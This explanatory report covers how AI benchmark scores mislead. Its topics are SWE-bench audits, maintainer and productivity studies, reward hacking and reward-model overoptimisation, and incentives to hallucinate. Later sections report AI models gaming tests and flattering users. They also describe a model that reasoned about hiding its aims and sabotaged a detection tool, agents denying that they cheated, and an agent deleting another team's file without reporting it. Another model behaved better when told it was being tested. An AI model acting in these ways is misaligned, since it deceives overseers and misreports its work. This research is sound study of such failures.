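| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta's AutomationBench score for Opus 5 is nearly twice the one Anthropic reported for its own model, so Meta was not simply marking down its rivals. Both companies found that Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reader who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would conclude that Sol was far ahead. Marie suspects that the companies used different benchmark versions, tools, time limits or scoring, but the tables don't give enough detail to tell which.

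The harness, the software around the model, is often the hardest condition to compare. It gives the model instructions and tools, controls what it can remember during a long task, and determines whether it may retry after an error. According to Marie, the coding harness SWE-agent raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo model by 10.7 percentage points. That is more than the eight-point gap between the highest and lowest of September's DeepSWE scores.

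Even a developer that tries to be fair has trouble with harnesses. For the first Muse Spark, Meta generally gave each rival the better of its published score and Meta's own measurement. It also averaged some coding results over 15 attempts per problem, which reduces noise. But where a rival had published no score for a task that required tools, Meta ran the test in its own harness, which it acknowledged might not bring out the rival's best performance. Tuning the harness separately for every model would be fairer to the rivals in one respect, but the scores would then also depend on how much work Meta put into tuning for each model.

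## How far do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Even when a test is fair, customers still need to know whether a model that scores ten points higher will do their own work better. The best evidence comes from coding, where the people who run the software projects used in the benchmarks can judge the models' solutions by their usual standards. Researchers have also timed programmers working with and without AI.

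### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 open-source projects that had already resolved them. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own set of code changes, or patch.

Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, then determine the grade. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. If any test fails, the model fails the task.

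Grading by tests can pass an incomplete or badly written patch if the tests don't cover its faults, and it can fail a good patch if the tests require something that the issue never mentioned. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

### OpenAI's two audits

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

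In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One such task was to make a diagram-drawing tool use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task description didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults together and the tests covered all three.

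The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because they were hard. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If those 82 tasks were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect model would score 83.6%, so the best models had little room left to improve.

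GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce human-written fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

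OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it in training. The audit is good evidence that memorization helped on some tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points memorization added. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after a second audit found that many of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In the audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate team of engineers judged 249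 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

As in the earlier benchmark, many of the faults lower scores because the tests were too strict or the instructions left out a requirement. Other faults raise scores, such as weak tests that let an incomplete fix pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the fault. The agents put this share at 4.1%.

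If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least ten points from broken tasks. The model may have passed those with an incomplete fix, a lucky guess about what the tests checked, or a remembered answer.

Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise. If models had gone from passing none of them to passing all of them, they would have gained 30 of the 57 points, so at least 27 must have come from tasks in which the audit found no fault. Some of those answers may also have been in the training data, but in February no model could recite a complete SWE-Bench Pro fix.

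### What project maintainers would accept

After a patch passes the tests in a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and decides whether to merge it into the main code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study that used maintainers' decisions as an audit measure for SWE-bench Verified.

METR paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any others. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected.

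The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by human programmers, without being told which ones they were. Their projects had previously merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ, or change their minds, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and the maintainers would accept 24 of them. The adjusted acceptance rate is 24% ÷ 0.68, or about 35%, which is 25 points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 36 points. METR's average gaps across the five models were similar, at 24 points with the adjustment and 35 without. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

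Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the problem. These reasons also show progress that can't be seen in the acceptance rate. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus's failures were due to code quality alone, whereas the older model's patches had failed the tests.

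#### How far the result can be trusted

The gap doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions would have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks they normally run. They may have recognised old human patches from their own projects, or guessed from the style that a patch was AI-written.

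The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so there is little reason to expect exactly 24 points on another project, let alone another benchmark. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR did not choose the 31 at random, and OpenAI's audit found many hard tasks whose tests could reject correct patches. If maintainers would have accepted more of the patches that failed, the true gap is smaller.

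Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance did. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the gap was growing, though it is strong evidence that a gap existed.

All five models were more than a year old by December 2026, and models have become much better at coding since, so the 24-point gap is not a reliable correction for a current model's score. A newer benchmark, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, includes the maintainer's standard in its grading.

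### Do programmers finish sooner?

A patch that a maintainer would accept may still save no time if the programmer spends hours explaining the task and checking the result. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved developers time. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Leading models could by then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks unaided, so the slowdown surprised METR and most other experts.

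METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. The ten developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers were about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals ran from a sizeable speed-up to a 9% slowdown, so both results are consistent with no effect.

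The bigger problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the few tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. On all ten, AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 45.2, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the tenth, the recorded total falls from 45 hours to 43.2, a saving of 4%. For this reason, METR believes its estimates probably understate the true speed-up, although it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers for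 other reasons. Time records were also unreliable because people worked on other things while their AI agents ran.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of chosen tasks by giving everyone the same one. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is direct evidence that a newer model helped people more, but the pilot covered only one task, and success on that task could be measured exactly.

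Companies care about finished software, which also depends on the people who review the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that had not yet adopted them. AI agents increased the amount of code written by 30% and submissions for review by 23%. But the number of completed tasks and features did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

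Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and more submissions needed corrections. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms were completing the same number of tasks but choosing bigger ones. The models may have been as good as their scores suggested and still added little, because the firms had no more people to check the code than before. A firm that reorganised its reviews might gain more.

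### Wrong scores, right rankings?

A buyer choosing between two models doesn't need accurate scores if the better model still scores higher. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) defends benchmarks on this ground but accepts much of the case against them, including Goodhart's law. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes Hardt calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

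Hardt's main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. Models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other collections of images. For a severe test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. Hardt reports that when they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. However, their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

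Every design in the ImageNot comparison learned from the same data, but developers of language models choose their own training data, and one may have given its model far more practice at a particular kind of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) shows that this can change how models rank. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems that should test much the same ability. After the researchers gave every model similar preparation for each test, the rankings agreed much better. This supports Hardt's view that the benchmarks contain a common signal, but the scores in launch announcements come from models that have not been prepared equally.

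METR's merge study provides a rough check on coding rankings. METR used the results to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
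| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet comes first by either standard, so a buyer who took the top model would have chosen well. GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last because maintainers objected more to the quality of its code. These estimates are noisy, and METR warns against reading much into them beyond the general drop. Still, the tests didn't measure readability, so a ranking based on them can easily misplace a model whose code is hard to read.

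### Gains outside benchmarks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), reports how often AI agents complete tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the share completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These tasks came from the researchers' work rather than a benchmark. But better models may not account for the whole increase, because the researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed.

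In real work, models succeeded at much shorter tasks than benchmarks had implied. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by the same models' benchmark results. The benchmark-based length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may not reflect the models' ability, because nobody could complete some real requests as written, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison also relies on converting a general index of benchmark scores into task lengths. Neither point undermines the rise within OpenAI's own figures.

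Mathematics provides firmer evidence, because a computer can check a complete proof step by step. The style of a proof doesn't affect whether it passes, and a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new results from an internal model, many with computer-checkable proofs. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard in a precise technical sense. Mathematicians had wanted that answer for its own sake, and no benchmark score was involved.

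The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A proof checker rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, so such errors give reason to doubt the results that only people had read, but not those with a computer-checked proof.

Progress has been slower where no such check exists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The models did worse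 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

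## What do AI models learn when they are trained on a score?

Scores shape a model's behaviour long before anyone publishes them. After teaching a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle many times. For a coding model, the cycle might go like this:

1. The model makes 16 attempts to fix the same bug.
2. Automatic tests give each attempt 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
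3. Training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like those that passed become more likely and attempts like those that failed become less likely.

The developer is the principal, the model is the agent, the test result is the measure, and working software is the outcome. Suppose five of the 16 attempts pass. Four of them fix the bug, and the fifth only returns the answers needed to pass the tests. All five score 1, so training reinforces them equally. On a harder bug, the only attempt to pass may be a fake one, in which case training reinforces only faking.

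Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A score can also mislead without cheating. As in the model of divided effort, training does nothing for qualities the tests leave out, such as the readability that project maintainers wanted in code.

### Where the comparison with a paid worker fails

Training changes the model itself, whereas a bonus gives a salesperson a reason to act differently. When Wells Fargo dropped its sales targets, its staff no longer had a reason to open fake accounts. When a developer stops rewarding a shortcut, the model keeps taking it until further training removes the habit. The closest human parallel is surrogation, in which people keep chasing a measure after the bonus has gone. One reason economists give for keeping incentives weak is that workers need extra pay for bearing risk. That reason doesn't apply to a model, but rewarding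 a score can still distort its behavior.

Training does not reliably produce a model that pursues the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into three errors: the model may be unable to represent the best behaviour, its training examples cover only part of what it will meet later, and training stops before it reaches the best available result. The paper gives the example of an image model that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and then failed to recognise insects elsewhere. Similarly, a coding model with a perfect training score might have learned to write sound code, to satisfy whatever tests it finds, or to apply a few tricks that happened to work. All three produce the same score but lead to very different behaviour on a new task.

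Maier and colleagues prove only that a model never matches its objective perfectly, which is also true of employees. Experiments are needed to find out how large the gap becomes.

### Can a stand-in reward be impossible to game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a measure unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises its expected value can never lower the expected outcome.

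In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the measure is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises its reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. If the robot earns 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, the measure is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Any gain in reward then adds at least 1 point of value, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1.

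This holds only if the robot cleans each room either every day or never. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days. It scores an average of 0.6 and cleans an average of 0.6 rooms a day. Another cleans the attic on half of days and the kitchen every day. It scores 0.5 but cleans 1.5 rooms a day, so the measure favours the worse robot.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When an agent can mix its actions in any proportion, a measure is unhackable only if it ranks every possible way of behaving exactly as the outcome does. The one exception is a reward that is the same whatever the agent does, which is useless for training. Baker's model of distorted bonuses helps explain why. Unless the vectors for the measure and the outcome point in the same direction, some small change in the mix of actions raises one and lowers the other. With a finite list of behaviours,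 by contrast, a useful unhackable measure always exists. That result is of little help for language models, because they pick each word according to probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a measure counts as hackable if a model could game it, even if the model never will. A robot learning to wash dishes will never discover a behaviour that scores badly on dishes and solves climate change, yet the definition would count such a behaviour against the measure. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) agreed, and proposed judging a measure by whether it is a reasonable guide to the outcome before training, and whether training on it then pushes the outcome below an acceptable level.

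### Pushing a learned reward too far

No automatic test can score a summary or a piece of advice, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the first model's answers during training. It measures human approval, but with errors that training can exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much damage those errors do. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the outcome. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores.

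In the simpler of their two methods, a language model writes n answers to a question and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n puts more pressure on the measure. The researchers expressed this pressure as d, the square root of a standard statistical distance (the KL divergence) between the selected answers and the model's usual ones, which here is

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

They found that the gold score followed the formula

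R = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how useful the measure is at first and β how quickly it goes wrong. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. The table shows the pattern for made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall that followed a slightly different formula.

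Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. A developer that publishes the best of 27 noisy ratings exaggerates its model's quality, but on average it doesn't pick a worse model than it would at random. If the reward model's errors were simple noise like this, the gold score would grow more slowly than the measured one but would never fall. The fall implies that the reward model scored some answers highly because of features that made them worse.

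Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not exploit the measure any faster, which surprised the researchers. All of these results come from using one model in place of people, whose judgements are less consistent.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model to exploit. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation.

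Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely push for a given amount of human feedback. In their model, the gain in quality can be no more than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence (d squared), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Beyond the point where K equals the logarithm, more pressure brings no more real improvement and risks making the answers worse. Because M sits inside a logarithm, feedback has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling by only about 40% if p is 1. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, though these again used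 a large model as the judge.

### How approval ratings made GPT-4o a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

In an account published that May, OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

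Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The users' reaction was a poor check because the new reward also came from users. The experts' unease was closer to an audit measure, and OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to it.

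### Why models guess when they don't know

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Grammar follows patterns, so a model can learn it from many examples, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

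Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. But most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the model's score and might raise it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

The remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, and "I don't know" still scores 0. A model with a chance p of being right expects to score

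p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A benchmark designed to elicit answers only when a model is at least 75% sure should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each error.

In a hypothetical 100-question test, two models can each answer 60 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 40. One outputs "I don't know" for those 40, while the other guesses and gets, on average, 8 right and 32 wrong.

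| Deduction for a wrong answer | Confidence needed (t) | Careful model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −28 |

Without a deduction for false answers, the guessing model ranks first despite giving 32 of them. Leaderboards help sell models, so a developer has a commercial reason to prefer the guessing model. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding specialised hallucination tests will achieve little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, is a later version of their argument.

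The arithmetic shows that most benchmarks reward guessing. Outsiders can't tell from it how much of models' guessing comes from the scoring, because they don't know how each developer scored answers in training.

The right threshold t depends on the use, since a doctor may want a much higher one than someone writing a pub quiz. Earlier training methods that deducted points for errors had a single built-in threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow whatever threshold the user states in the prompt, which an earlier attempt had failed to do.

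### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a coding model that fakes its way past a test can learn something much broader than one bad trick. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's real training program that they knew allowed such cheating.

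The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about hiding its aims from its developers. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of cases. Standard safety training then made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in some of its work as an agent.

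Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable prevented most of the spread of misbehaviour to other situations, although the model still exploited the tests. The reward was the same with or without this instruction, so the reward alone can't have caused the broader misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on human writing associates breaking rules with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that permission removes the association. Similarly, employees who believe a practice is legitimate need not think of themselves as dishonest.

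Because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the descriptions of cheating, the experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it does. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found a similar effect using 8,993 tasks that varied in how much harm a cheat would do. Training a model to cheat where the harm was minor made it cheat much more where the harm was serious.

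Cheating can also spread without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents that could see one another's work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had a teammate's work to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Agents also faced a new problem with no shared work to look at. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

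Some researchers fear that this pattern will become catastrophic in more capable models. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that systems trained on what people can measure could gradually steer society away from what people want. Christiano also feared that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Maier and colleagues argue that developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose models, because nobody can tell in advance where a measure will stop tracking what people want.

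The experiments support the first step of this argument, that training on scores can teach models to game them, and that gaming can grow into worse behaviour. They don't show that a catastrophe would follow. Aouad and colleagues' formula locates the breaking point only for answers to single questions, in a setting where the researchers could look up the true score, so it is at most a partial answer to Maier and colleagues. No such score exists for a model that works on its own for days.

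### How often do current models cheat?

Estimates of how often models cheat depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models from an earlier generation, found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one that had learned mainly by reinforcement learning cheated much more, which is some evidence that training on scores is responsible. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

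Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks that offer a way to cheat and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

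| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than most others, and Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Small differences mean little, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a margin like that is far too small to explain the gap between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some of the same mixed interests as the company behind Arena.

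A low cheating rate could mean that a model has stopped cheating, or that it behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. In some runs that looked honest at first, the numbers in Fable 5.2's description of its solution differed from those in its code.

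This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 still cheated least, at about 10%, and Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time, although Gray Swan had scored both at 4.1%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but secrecy doesn't help if a model can recognize a test from the task itself.

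## What happens when companies count how much their staff use AI?

Companies that pay for AI agents want to know whether employees use them well. That is hard to observe, but the bill shows how much employees use them, because AI developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, so a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*).

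An agent uses far more tokens, because it sends its instructions and the material it has read back to the model at every step. If an agent works with 20,000 tokens of code and takes 50 steps, it sends a million tokens, even if it changes only one line. That costs $5 at the price Munis gives for one Claude model, $5 per million tokens. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a study of the software company JetBrains, found that the median request to an agent contained about 400 times as many tokens as the reply.

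Employers use token counts to set budgets, to see who has adopted AI and sometimes to judge engineers. Few record what employees ask AI agents to do, so the count is often all they have. Some executives have treated a high count as a sign of a good engineer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. But an exceptional engineer may use many tokens because they take on more work, in which case using as many would not make a colleague exceptional.

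### Rankings at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

In early 2026, a Meta employee built a ranking of the company's more than 85,000 staff by token use. It displayed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days it logged more than 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million per employee. The top user's 281 billion tokens would have cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The ranking disappeared in April, two days after The Information reported on it. Meta told Fortune that the employee had decided to remove it and that the company had not asked them to.

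Engineers at Meta told Gergely, who writes *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that people who ranked near the top for AI use were producing throwaway work. Gergely estimates that the month's tokens cost Meta at least $100 million after discounts and attributes much of this to waste, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much was wasted. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra use because it could train its own coding model on the records. If that guess is right, token use was closer to what the company wanted than it appeared.

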